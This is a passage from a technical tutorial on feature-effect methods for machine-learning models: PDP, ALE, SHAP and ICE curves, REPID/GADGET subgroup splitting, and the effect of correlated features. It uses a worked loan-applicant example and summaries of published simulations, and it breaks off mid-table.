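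$$\widetilde{\mathrm{ALE}}_j(z_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in I_k} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big]$$

Step 5 centres the curve:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(z_m) = \widetilde{\mathrm{ALE}}_j(z_m) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\, \widetilde{\mathrm{ALE}}_j(z_k)$$

With the same four incomes as interval ends, each interval contains two applicants.

| Interval | Applicants | Differences | Average | Running total | Centred |
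|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start, at 1) | | | | 0 | −14 |
| 1 to 2 | A, B | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | −12 |
| 2 to 4 | C, D | 4, 8 | 6 | 8 | −6 |
| 4 to 10 | E, F | 18, 30 | 24 | 32 | 18 |

For example, the model predicts 66 for applicant D at an income of 4 and 58 at an income of 2, a difference of 8. The constant in step 5 is (2 × 2 + 2 × 8 + 2 × 32) / 6 = 14.

For each unit of income, the ALE curve rises by 2 points in the first interval, 3 in the second and 4 in the third, while the PDP rises by 3 in every interval. The ALE curve gets steeper because the high earners in the table have more savings, and the model gives more weight to income when savings are high. The PDP uses the average savings of all six applicants at every income.

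For $n$ applicants and $K$ grid values, the PDP takes one model evaluation per applicant at each grid value, or $K \times n$ in total, which is 24 here. The ALE curve takes two per applicant however many intervals there are, or $2n$ in total, which is 12 here. For the US census data on 30,162 people that Apley also analyses, a PDP with 50 grid values would take about 1.5 million evaluations and an ALE curve about 60,000. For a surface that shows the joint effect of two features, Apley reports that a PDP takes 625 times as many evaluations as ALE.

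### Choosing the grid

The grid can have equal steps or follow the feature's quantiles. The latter puts about the same number of applicants between neighbouring values. Molnar and colleagues recommend quantiles for PDPs, and Apley uses them in all his examples.

Equal steps work badly when a feature is skewed. With interval boundaries at 1, 4, 7 and 10, the first interval would contain four of the six applicants and the other two would contain one each. If F's income were 20 instead of 10, the middle of three equal intervals would be empty, and the ALE calculation would have nothing to average there. A PDP has a height at every grid value because it uses all the rows each time, so it can show a smooth curve even across a range of incomes that nobody has.

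Quantiles have the opposite weakness, because they put grid values far apart where applicants are few. The last interval in the example runs from 4 to 10, and a plotting program would join its ends with a straight line. If the model's prediction jumped at an income of 7, the curve would show a gradual rise. The analyst can add a few grid values to a PDP in such a range with little extra computation. But adding intervals to an ALE curve leaves fewer applicants in each, which makes the averages noisier.

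ALE also requires the feature's values to have an order. For a feature such as loan purpose, the analyst would first have to decide which purposes are neighbours, so a PDP with one average per category is simpler.

### SHAP dependence plots

A third option is the SHAP dependence plot, a scatter plot with one dot per applicant. Each dot's horizontal position is the applicant's income, and its vertical position is the signed SHAP value of that income.

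The average prediction for the six applicants is 66. Revealing applicant F's income first raises the expected prediction by 14, to 80, which is the height of the PDP at 10. Revealing her savings first raises the expected prediction to 71.7, and then revealing her income raises it by 28.3, to 100. The SHAP value of her income is the average of the two increases from revealing it, about 21.2. For applicants A to E, the values are −9.8, −7.3, −4.8, −2.7 and 3.5. The dots rise from left to right, and they would fall if the effect reversed.

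In an additive model, the dots lie exactly on the centred PDP, but in this model the SHAP value for income also depends on the applicant's savings. Two applicants with the same income can therefore have different SHAP values, so in a large table the dots may form a cloud rather than a line. An analyst who already computes mean absolute SHAP values can draw this plot without running the model again if she keeps the signed values. If the SHAP values have not been computed, this option usually takes the most computation of the three, because the number of feature combinations to evaluate doubles with every added feature unless the software has a shortcut for the type of model.

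### What correlated features do

The PDP calculation gave applicant C, who has no savings, an income of 10. Nobody in the table combines a high income with no savings, and if the same is true of the training data, the model's prediction of 70 is an extrapolation. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, gives the extreme example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Testing the importance of pregnancy by shuffling it requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

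Apley simulated the problem with 200 rows in which two features, both between about 0 and 1, were nearly equal. The outcome was exactly $x_1 + x_2^2$. He fitted a decision tree with 100 end points, about the best size according to cross-validation, which tests a model on rows left out of its training. At low values of $x_1$, the PDP was much too high because it used the tree's predictions for rows with a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$. The data contained no such rows, and the tree greatly overestimated their outcomes. The ALE curve for $x_1$ was close to the true effect, a straight line.

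Apley then added noise to the outcome, replaced the tree with a small neural network and repeated the simulation 50 times. The networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation, though with this much noise, any result above about 97.2% was due to chance. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the PDPs were so inaccurate that Apley considers them of little use. High accuracy doesn't prevent inaccurate PDPs, because an accuracy test uses only combinations of feature values that occur in the data.

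Different kinds of model extrapolate differently. In one simulation by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, the outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Random forests learned this correctly where there were data, but in the empty corners their predictions also varied with $x_2$. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same rectangular region, and a region that extends into an empty corner contains only rows from outside that corner. For a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, some trees use rows where both are high and others use rows where both are low. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so its own prediction is too low. Neural networks had no consistent error in the corners, but their predictions there differed widely between training runs.

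Shuffling a column creates the same unrealistic rows, so PFI has the same problem. To measure it, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou simulated an outcome that depended linearly on ten features, all with the same spread. The first five had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients from 0 to 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows and ranked the features by PFI. When all the features were independent, all three kinds of model gave the same correct ranking. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked them above the three other features with a coefficient of 1, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly because the true relationship was linear, so their predictions were also accurate for the unrealistic rows.

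In another version, the correlated pair had coefficients of 0.8, so their average rank should have been 4, counting from the least important. With strong correlation, their average rank fell toward 4 as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 rows, but it never went below 5.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou treat the importance score as an estimate of a true relationship, as distinct from a "model audit", which only describes what a given model does. For an audit, the PDP in the lender's example is correct, because the model would predict 70 for a high earner without savings. But if no such person applies, that prediction affects nobody. Two models could make the same prediction for every real applicant and still have different PDPs, which is a serious drawback for an analyst who wants to know whether the model's use of income has changed.

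### Remedies

For importance scores, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou recommend replacing ordinary shuffling with either giving applicants only incomes that are plausible for them or retraining without the real income column. Either way, the analyst needs at least one additional model. They consider it best to do both, replacing income with plausible values and then retraining. Retraining alone can produce odd results. When the features predict the outcome only weakly, adding a shuffled column can improve a model's accuracy.

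These scores give correlated features less importance than PFI does, which can change the ranking. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest with 14 features to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high by PFI but quite low when they shuffled it and retrained the model. An analyst who kept only the top features by PFI might have chosen temperature over the year, which could have made the model worse.

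Effect curves are harder to repair, because averaging only over realistic cases mixes up the effects of correlated features. Apley shows this for marginal plots, which would plot, for example, the average prediction for applicants whose real income is near each value. In his simulation, where $x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1$, a marginal plot for $x_1$ shows roughly $x_1 + x_1^2$ instead of $x_1$. Hooker and Mentch warn of the same error when an analyst averages only the realistic part of each ICE curve.

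ALE avoids this by subtracting two predictions for the same row. In the simulation, each difference is

$$(z_k + x_2^2) - (z_{k-1} + x_2^2) = z_k - z_{k-1}$$

so the contribution of $x_2$ cancels out before any averaging takes place. The two predictions are also close to the row's real values, so there is little extrapolation as long as the intervals are narrow. In the six-applicant table, the last interval is so wide that E, whose income is 6, still has to move to 10.

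Hooker and Mentch also suggest approximating the model with a sum of curves, one per feature, fitted to the model's predictions on real rows. This avoids extrapolation too, but the curves describe the approximation, which leaves out interactions between features.

SHAP values can have the same problem. To calculate F's value, we combined her income with the zero savings of applicants A, B and C. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou point out that some implementations of Shapley values also combine values from different people in this way and can be just as misleading.

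### One model with two different curves

Even when a model extrapolates without error, its PDP and ALE curve can look very different. Suppose the model is exactly $f = x_1 x_2$, and both features are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$. The PDP for $x_1$ at any value $x$ is $x$ times the mean of $x_2$. That mean is 0, so the PDP is flat.

For the ALE curve, we need the effect of a small increase in $x_1$, which is $x_2$ per unit. Among rows where $x_1$ is about $z$, the average of $x_2$ is $\rho z$. Adding up these effects from left to right and centring the result gives

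$$\mathrm{ALE}_1(x) = \int \rho z \, dz - \text{constant} = \frac{\rho}{2}\,(x^2 - 1)$$

(Apley omits the factor of ½, but his definition implies it.) If the two features are nearly equal, $\rho$ is close to 1 and the curve is $x^2/2$ shifted down by a half.

Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the prediction by 0.2 in a row where both features are about 2, and lowers it by 0.2 where both are about −2. The ALE curve therefore falls on the left and rises on the right. The PDP combines every value of $x_1$ with every value of $x_2$, and the positive and negative predictions cancel out.

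The PDP shows what the average prediction would be if every row had a given value of $x_1$ and kept its own $x_2$. The ALE curve shows how the prediction responds to small changes in $x_1$ among the rows that have about that value. Neither shows how the prediction changes from one real row to another, where it follows a curve closer to $x^2$. Going from a row where both features are 1 to a row where both are 2 raises the prediction by 3, and the ALE curve for $x_1$ accounts for half of that.

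Apley thinks it is unclear which of the two curves is more meaningful here, and stresses that when the interaction is strong, the analyst should look at both features together. For the lender, the ALE curve seems more relevant because it describes the applicants the lender actually gets. But the ALE curve also depends on the correlation between the features. If that correlation disappeared, the ALE curve would become flat too, even with the same model. Only the curves for individual rows would then show that $x_1$ still mattered.

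If a model is additive, its PDP and ALE curve have the same shape. If it is the product of a function of $x_1$ and a function of the other features, the PDP for $x_1$ always has the shape of the first function, but the ALE curve is guaranteed to have that shape only if $x_1$ is independent of the other features. The model of the six applicants is such a product, apart from the constant 50, which is why its PDP is straight and its ALE curve bends.

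### How accurate an estimated curve is

A curve calculated from a finite table would come out differently with other rows. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separate this error from errors in the model itself. For a PDP, the variance that comes from the choice of rows is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x, X_{-j})\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of rows. If the analyst centres the curve and the feature has no interactions, this error disappears, because all the ICE curves then have the same shape. For an ALE curve, the main part of the variance at $z_m$ is

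$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the differences within interval $k$. Each interval adds its own error, and each average uses only the $n_k$ rows in that interval. With $K$ equally full intervals, the error grows with $K/n$ instead of $1/n$.

Heiß and colleagues tested this on three simulated datasets with known true functions. They used XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, and an additive model with smooth curves and pairwise interactions. They tuned one version of each for accuracy and deliberately overfit another. The samples had 1,250 or 10,000 rows, and each curve was calculated at 100 grid values. They calculated the curves on the training data, on a held-out fifth of the sample, and by cross-validation, where they averaged the curves of five models, each calculated on rows left out of that model's training. They repeated each setup 30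 times.

In one dataset, the true function was $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1 x_2$, and the first two features had a correlation of 0.9. Because of the interaction, the true PDP and ALE curves of $x_1$ differ. Apart from constants, the PDP is $x_1$ and the ALE curve is $x_1 + 0.45x_1^2$. Heiß and colleagues compared each estimate with its own true curve. The table shows the typical size of the bias for $x_1$, calculated on held-out data from samples of 10,000 rows.

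| Tuned model | Bias of PDP | Bias of ALE curve |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Additive model with interactions | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The features have a standard deviation of 1, so a bias of 0.42 is large. The bias was 0.54 with the smaller sample, so using eight times as much data reduced it by less than a quarter. Extrapolation is the likely cause. The smooth additive model can represent the true function and continue it into regions without data, while XGBoost, which consists of trees, cannot.

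The ALE curve was more sensitive than the PDP to the choice of rows. Heiß and colleagues kept each tuned XGBoost model from the smaller samples fixed and recalculated its curves on new sets of 250 rows. The variance was 0.0004 for the PDP of $x_1$ and 0.0140 for its ALE curve, or standard deviations of about 0.02 and 0.12. With 100 grid values, each interval contains only two or three of the 250 rows. An analyst with so few rows should use far fewer intervals, or more rows if possible.

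The training data can supply more rows. Analysts disagree about whether using it is safe, since a model may have overfitted it. Heiß and colleagues found that it introduced negligible bias, even in models they had deliberately overfitted, and that the extra rows made the curves more accurate. The advice to calculate PFI on test data therefore does not apply to effect curves. Cross-validation usually gave the lowest variance, but it averages the curves of five different models. This makes it a good way to estimate the true relationship, but less suitable for describing the one model that a lender uses.

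The simulations had few features and only two kinds of model. Heiß and colleagues also leave open what happens when the rows used for the curve come from a different distribution than the training data, as they often will when a lender draws a curve for this year's applicants.

### Reading a curve

The analyst should plot the feature's distribution under the curve, as a histogram or a small mark for each applicant. A steep section matters little if very few applicants fall in it, and it may also be wrong. At the ends of the range, the model has learned from few cases and an ALE interval may contain only a handful of rows. Heiß and colleagues left out the first and last grid values to avoid such boundary effects. An analyst could similarly ignore the curve below the 5th percentile and above the 95th unless enough applicants fall there.

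She should also be careful when comparing distant points on an ALE curve, because the curve combines different people's responses. The curve for the six applicants rises by 32 points between incomes of 1 and 10, but A and B determine its first section, and E and F determine its last. Over the same range, the prediction would rise by 18 points for an applicant without savings and by 45 for one with savings of 3. The slope at a given income is easier to interpret than the total rise because it describes applicants who have about that income.

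None of these curves shows what would happen to repayment if somebody's income changed. Suppose that people in secure jobs earn more and also repay more reliably, and job security is not among the features. The model will learn a rising curve for income even if the extra money makes no difference. Now suppose that people who get a raise save part of it, and their savings help them repay. The PDP for income leaves out this benefit because it holds savings fixed. An analyst who wanted to read the PDP as the full causal effect of income would have to assume that the model captures the true relationship, that its features include everything that influences both income and repayment, and that income doesn't affect any other feature.

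The same caution applies when a curve reverses direction. The lender's risky loan would make the income curve slope downwards, even though higher incomes would not have made anyone less able to repay.

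## Checking whether an average curve hides opposite effects

An effect curve is an average over applicants, and opposite effects can cancel out in it. Suppose the lender makes personal loans and business loans, which are equally common at every income. For personal loans, each additional standard deviation of income raises the predicted repayment by 2 points. For business loans, it lowers the prediction by 2 points. Let $x_1$ be income, which follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let $x_2$ be +1 for a personal loan and −1 for a business loan. Measured from the overall average, the prediction is

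$$f = 2\,x_1 x_2$$

At any income $x$, half the predictions that the PDP averages are $2x$ and half are $-2x$, so the PDP is zero everywhere. The ALE curve is flat too, because a small rise in income raises half the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount. An analyst who looked only at these curves would conclude that income does not affect the model's predictions.

The importance scores would show her mistake. Shuffling replaces an applicant's income, $x_1$, with somebody else's, $x_1'$, and changes the prediction by $2x_2(x_1' - x_1)$. The square of this change is $4(x_1' - x_1)^2$, because $x_2^2$ is always 1, and the squared difference between two random incomes averages 2. If the model is correct, PFI is 4 × 2 = 8, the same as if income raised everyone's prediction by 2 points. The mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.80, half the 1.60 it would be if income raised everyone's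 prediction, because Shapley values split an interaction evenly between the two features.

Now suppose retraining swaps the effects of income for the two kinds of loan, so the model becomes $f = -2\,x_1 x_2$. The effect of income has reversed for every applicant, but PFI is still 8, the mean absolute SHAP value is still 0.80, and both curves are still flat.

### Individual curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting the ICE curves that the PDP averages, one for each applicant $i$:

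$$\mathrm{ICE}_i(x) = f(x, x_{i,-j})$$

In the example, every ICE curve is a straight line with a slope of +2 or −2, so the plot looks like an X. The analyst can see that the model uses income and that income's effect depends on something else.

She still can't see the reversal, because the new model produces the same X. The applicants whose lines used to rise now have falling lines, and vice versa, but nothing in the plot identifies them. She has to colour each line by loan type. The rising lines then belong to personal loans under the old model and to business loans under the new one. A two-feature plot, which gives the average prediction for each combination of income and loan type, contains the same information:

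| Income | Old model, personal | Old model, business | New model, personal | New model, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below average | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 above average | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a similar simulation. They drew 1,000 rows with three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the outcome

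$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \text{noise}$$

$\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0)$ is 1 if $X_3$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so the slope of $X_2$ is +5 in half of the rows and −5 in the other half. The PDP for $X_2$ from a fitted gradient-boosting model suggested no meaningful relationship with the prediction, while the ICE curves were nearly straight lines that either rose or fell.

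If a model learned this formula exactly, the PDP of $X_1$ would have a slope of 0.2 and the PDP of $X_2$ would be flat. Greenwell's importance score measures how much the PDP varies, so it would be higher for $X_1$ than for $X_2$. The PFI of $X_2$, however, would be 625 times that of $X_1$, because $5^2$ is 625 times $0.2^2$.

Real ICE curves are harder to read, because applicants also differ in their other features and their curves start at different heights. A centred ICE curve removes these differences by subtracting the applicant's prediction at a reference value $x^*$:

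$$\mathrm{ICE}_i(x) - \mathrm{ICE}_i(x^*)$$

Goldstein and colleagues recommend the lowest or highest observed value as the reference. If the analyst uses the lowest, every curve starts at zero, and its height at the right-hand end is the effect of moving that applicant across the whole range. In an additive model, all the centred curves coincide. Another version plots the slope of each curve, with the standard deviation of the slopes underneath, to show where in the range the feature's effect differs most between applicants.

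"Peeking Inside the Black Box" applied centring to a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The partial dependence plot (PDP) for the average age of the homes was nearly flat, but some of the centred curves rose and others fell, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms showed that older homes went with higher predicted prices in neighbourhoods with large homes, and with lower predicted prices elsewhere.

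Goldstein and colleagues found such cancellation in data from a clinical trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. They trained a model to predict the severity of each patient's depression after 15 weeks. Its PDP showed no difference between the treatments, but switching treatment changed individual patients' predicted scores by between −3 and +3 points, a range they call highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

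With so few patients and 37 other features, a flexible model might find such differences by chance, so Goldstein and colleagues used a visual test. They fitted a model in which the treatment could not interact with anything, created artificial outcomes by adding reshuffled errors to its predictions, and trained the original kind of model on them. They repeated this to get 19 ICE plots that contained only chance interactions, and hid the real plot among them. A viewer who has not seen the real plot has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it by luck. They report that the real plot was clearly identifiable for the depression trial, but that the test gave only modest evidence of an interaction in a dataset on white wine.

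They also suggest marking each ICE curve at the row's real value, because the parts far from the mark may be extrapolations. In the wine data, the curves for wines with little alcohol fell and then rose as pH increased, but none of those wines had a pH in the range where the curves rose.

### Splitting the data into groups

An analyst has to guess which feature to colour by, and with 30 features may have to try 29 plots. The REPID method (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) searches for the feature automatically. It divides the applicants into groups whose ICE curves have similar shapes, then draws a separate PDP for each group.

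The method first centres each ICE curve by subtracting its own average over the grid. If $c_i(x)$ is the centred curve of applicant $i$ and $\bar{c}_G(x)$ is the average of these curves in group $G$, the spread of the group is

$$R(G) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{i \in G} \big(c_i(x_k) - \bar{c}_G(x_k)\big)^2$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the grid values. For every other feature and every possible threshold, REPID divides the applicants in two and adds up the spreads of the two groups. It chooses the split with the smallest total, then repeats the search within each group. Only interactions affect the spread, because centring removes everything about an applicant that doesn't change the shape of the curve.

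The six applicants from the previous section are enough to show a split. The model was $50 + 2 \times \text{income} + \text{income} \times \text{savings}$, so each applicant's ICE curve is a straight line with a slope of 2 plus their savings. For straight lines on a common grid, $R$ is proportional to the sum of squared differences between each slope and the average slope of its group, so the table uses this sum in place of $R$.

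| Split | Slopes in the two groups | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 8 |
| Savings of 0, or more | 2, 2, 2 and 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| Savings up to 1, or more | 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4, 5 | 1.25 |
| Savings up to 2, or more | 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3.2 |

The third row has the smallest sum, so REPID would separate the four applicants with savings of at most 1 from the other two. This split removes (8 − 1.25) / 8, or 84%, of the original spread. In the example with two kinds of loan, a split by loan type would remove all of the spread.

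Without a stopping rule, REPID could keep splitting until each applicant had a separate group. The analyst can limit the number of successive splits and set a minimum group size. She can also require each split to remove at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the spread that the previous split removed. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the next split in the example would have to remove at least 0.2 × 84%, or about 17%, of the original spread. Separating the slope of 3 from the three slopes of 2 would remove only 9%, and separating 4 from 5 would remove 6%, so the search would stop at two groups.

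Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio tried REPID on a random forest that predicted which of 891 passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. They allowed up to three successive splits, required at least 30 passengers per group and set $\gamma$ to 0.2. Splits by sex removed 28% of the spread, by passenger class 17%, by fare 13% and by port of embarkation 6%. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival dropped steeply between infancy and the age of 20 to 30. For women who had paid a high fare or travelled in a higher class, it was high at every age and rose slightly until 30. The PDP for all passengers, which fell until about 20 and then levelled off, described neither group well. The splits removed 64% of the spread in total, so passengers within the same group still differed considerably.

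REPID produces different groups for each feature it examines, which makes the results hard to combine. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) generalises it to a method called GADGET, which adds up the spreads of several features to find one set of groups that suits them all. GADGET also works with SHAP values and with ALE curves, for which it compares the applicants' prediction differences within each interval. The paper recommends between three and six levels of splits and a $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.25. The R package *GADGET* implements the method for PDPs and ALE curves.

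One test used a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington. A single split between working days and other days removed 88% of the spread for the hour of the day and the working-day feature together. On working days, the ALE curve for the hour had peaks at the rush hours and a dip around noon and in the afternoon. On other days, the pattern was the opposite. The ALE curve for all days did not show this difference.

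Another test used a model that predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score in the US criminal justice system, would rate a defendant as high-risk. On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants. GADGET split the 3,373 defendants by age and number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the spread. After the split, the differences by ethnicity and gender appeared especially large for people over 32 with many prior crimes and for younger people with few. An auditor who saw only the average difference could have underestimated the differences within these two groups.

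An analyst using SHAP values should recalculate them within each group. In a simulation by Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, the true slopes were +3 and −3, but the original SHAP values gave slopes of +1.5 and −1.5 because SHAP assigned half of the interaction to the other feature. *GRANITE* (2026) extends regional explanations to a wider family of methods and, for each method, restricts the baseline data to the region.

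*Regional Explanations* (2026) instead proposes scoring a feature's importance in each region by how much the error increases when the analyst removes the feature. In the lender's example, this score would be the same for personal and business loans, both before and after the reversal, so she would still need a curve for each group.

These searches can miss opposite effects that depend on two features together, because they choose one split at a time. Suppose the effect of income depends on both the loan type and whether the applicant is a new customer, so that $f = 2\,x_1 x_2 x_3$, where $x_3$ is also +1 or −1 with equal chance and unrelated to the rest. Splitting by loan type alone or by $x_3$ alone leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves in each group and removes none of the spread. Both splits are needed to separate the curves, and REPID might stop before trying them. Colouring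 by one feature fails for the same reason. Clustering the ICE curves by slope would separate the rising curves from the falling ones in this case, and the analyst could then look for the combination of features that distinguishes them.

### Setting importance against the curve

An analyst with many features needs a quick way to choose which ones to check for opposite effects. The clearest sign that a feature needs checking is high importance combined with a flat curve. Under squared error, she can compare the two exactly.

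When she shuffles incomes, an applicant's prediction moves from one point on the ICE curve to another. If income is independent of the other features, these are two random points, and the average squared difference between two random points is twice the variance of the curve. For a correct model, PFI is therefore twice the average variance of the ICE curves. That variance comes partly from the shape the curves have in common and partly from their differences:

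$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{PD}_j(X_j)\big) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(c_i(X_j) - \bar{c}(X_j)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the part of the score that the PDP accounts for. The second is the spread that REPID is designed to reduce, but averaged over applicants and incomes instead of summed. This second term is zero in an additive model. In the lender's example, the first term is 0 and the second is 8.

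The gap between PFI and twice the variance of the PDP therefore measures interaction, and it takes almost no extra work to compute if the analyst already has both. It can also reveal opposite effects when the curve is not flat. The table shows what happens when the share of personal loans changes and everything else stays the same.

| Share of personal loans | PFI | Slope of PDP | Twice the variance of PDP | Gap |
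|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 75% | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 1.6 | 5.12 | 2.88 |
| 98% | 8 | 1.92 | 7.37 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

With 75% personal loans, the PDP rises by 1 point per unit of income, although income doesn't have that effect on any applicant. The analyst would notice the gap of 6 out of 8. With 98% personal loans, the gap is only about 8% of the score and easy to overlook, although income has the opposite effect on one applicant in 50. If a small group matters to her, for legal reasons or because its loans are large, she should draw its curve separately, however small the gap is.

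A large gap can occur even when all the effects point in the same direction. The six applicants' ICE curves, for example, differ in steepness but all rise. To check for opposite effects, the analyst can count how many curves end lower than they start. If both directions are common, she can colour the curves or run REPID, then keep one curve per group for future comparisons. She needs those curves because the gap, like PFI, has no sign, so it is still 8 after the two kinds of loan swap effects.

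The H-statistic, a measure of interaction that Friedman and Popescu proposed in 2008, has the same limitation. It is the share of the variance in the predictions that comes from a feature's interactions with all the other features. It is 1, the maximum, for both of the lender's models. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues add that it is unclear which values count as high.

Some spread will also appear by chance, since a flexible model picks up spurious interactions from noise. A permutation test checks whether the real spread is larger than chance would produce. It shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model, and measures the spread of each feature's curves again. This is repeated at least 100 times, and a feature is flagged if its real spread exceeds 95% of the shuffled results. In a simulation where no feature had any effect, the test flagged each feature about 5% of the time, as intended. Of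 the ten features in the bicycle data, it flagged only the hour and working-day features. Because the model must be retrained so many times, the test suits a yearly review better than a quick check.

The comparison can fail for a frozen model. If income stops affecting repayment on both kinds of loan, the PFI of the model $2\,x_1 x_2$ falls to 0 while the PDP stays flat. Income then looks unused, although it still changes every applicant's prediction. The mean absolute SHAP value stays at 0.80, so the analyst should use it in this case to decide which curves to examine.

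Correlated features cause a more serious failure, because they can distort both PFI and the PDP. Suppose that everyone with an above-average income takes a personal loan and everyone else takes a business loan. For every real applicant, $2\,x_1 x_2$ is then equal to $2\,|x_1|$. A model that uses the first formula and one that uses the second would make identical predictions for all of them, but the check gives different answers:

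| Model | PFI of income | PDP of income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\,x_1 x_2$ | 8 | flat | 8 |
| $2\,\lvert x_1\rvert$ | 2.9 | V-shaped | 0 |

The first model appears to have a strong interaction only because shuffling and the PDP combine high incomes with business loans and low incomes with personal ones. The ALE curve is V-shaped for both models, as long as no interval spans the average income. But replacing the PDP with the ALE curve doesn't fix the check, because the first model's PFI would still be 8.

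In her doctoral thesis, Herbinger writes that differences between individual curves usually come from either interactions or extrapolation. An ICE plot doesn't show which unless the analyst marks the real values. The automatic searches can also go wrong. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows in which the slope of $x_1$ was +3 or −3 depending on whether $x_3$ was positive. They trained neural networks on 30 such samples and applied GADGET to each. Up to a correlation of 0.7 between $x_1$ and $x_3$, GADGET always split by the correct feature, $x_3$. At 0.9, the version using PDPs made its first split by the wrong feature in 30% of the samples. The version using SHAP values did so in one sample, and the version using ALE curves never did.

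This seems to contradict the REPID paper, which proves that correlation between the feature of interest and the others does not influence the splits. But the proof takes the ICE curves as given, and the supporting experiment used a linear model with the correct interaction terms, which also predicts correctly where there are no data. A neural network often predicts incorrectly there, so its ICE curves may be wrong before the search for splits begins.

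A search may find a real interaction but attribute it to the wrong feature. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that an interaction with one feature also increases the spread along other features correlated with it, so a method may split by any of these features. If business borrowers are mostly self-employed, REPID might split by employment this year and by loan type next year, even if the model has barely changed. The analyst should therefore use the same groups for both years' models.

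## Comparing two versions of a model

An effect curve depends on both the model and the rows that the analyst averages over. If she draws last year's curve from last year's applicants and this year's curve from this year's applicants, a difference between the curves could come from the model or from the applicants.

### A frozen model whose curve reverses

Take the loan model from the previous section, $f = 2\,x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is +1 for a personal loan and −1 for a business loan. Suppose that 75% of last year's loans were personal but only 25% of this year's are, and that loan type is unrelated to income in both years. The lender has not touched the model. The slope of the PDP for income is twice the average of $x_2$, which was

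$$2\,(0.75 - 0.25) = +1$$

last year and is

$$2\,(0.25 - 0.75) = -1$$

this year. The curve has turned upside down, although any given applicant would get the same prediction in both years. The ALE curve reverses too.

The importance scores stay the same. If the model is correct in both years, PFI is 8 whatever the mix of loans, as in the previous section. The SHAP value of income is $x_1(x_2 + \bar{x}_2)$, where $\bar{x}_2$ is the average of $x_2$ among the baseline applicants. If the analyst uses each year's own applicants as the baseline, the mean absolute SHAP value is about 1.00 in both years.

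In this case, the stable scores are a better guide to the model than the curve. The curve reversed because the mix of applicants changed, so an analyst would be wrong to report that the model had changed its use of income. The reversed curve still correctly shows that a higher income now lowers the prediction for most applicants.

If a frozen model is additive, changing the rows can only move its PDP up or down, so the centred curves coincide exactly, even in small samples. If a frozen model's centred PDP does change shape when the analyst changes the rows, the feature interacts with at least one other feature.

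### Four curves

To separate the two causes, the analyst can run both models on both years' applicants. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, distinguish the same cases: new rows with the same model, a new model with the same rows, and both at once. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the reference data: one sample of last year's applicants and one of this year's.
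2. Fix one grid of incomes for all the curves, within the range that is common in both years.
3. Calculate the curves of the old and the new model on each sample, which gives four curves.
4. Centre each curve by subtracting its average over the grid, and write down the amount subtracted.
5. Compare the two models on the same rows, then compare the two sets of rows under the same model.

The amount subtracted in step 4 is worth keeping because a lender would want to know if every prediction had dropped by 5 points. The grid must use the same units in both years. If the analyst standardises income afresh each year, a value of 1 can stand for $80,000 in one year and $90,000 in the next, and the curves will differ even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. For ALE curves, she needs the same interval boundaries throughout and enough applicants from each year in every interval.

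The table gives the slopes of the four PDPs in three situations. "The effects swap" means that retraining turns $2\,x_1x_2$ into $-2\,x_1x_2$.

| What changed | Old model, old rows | Old model, new rows | New model, old rows | New model, new rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of loans | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
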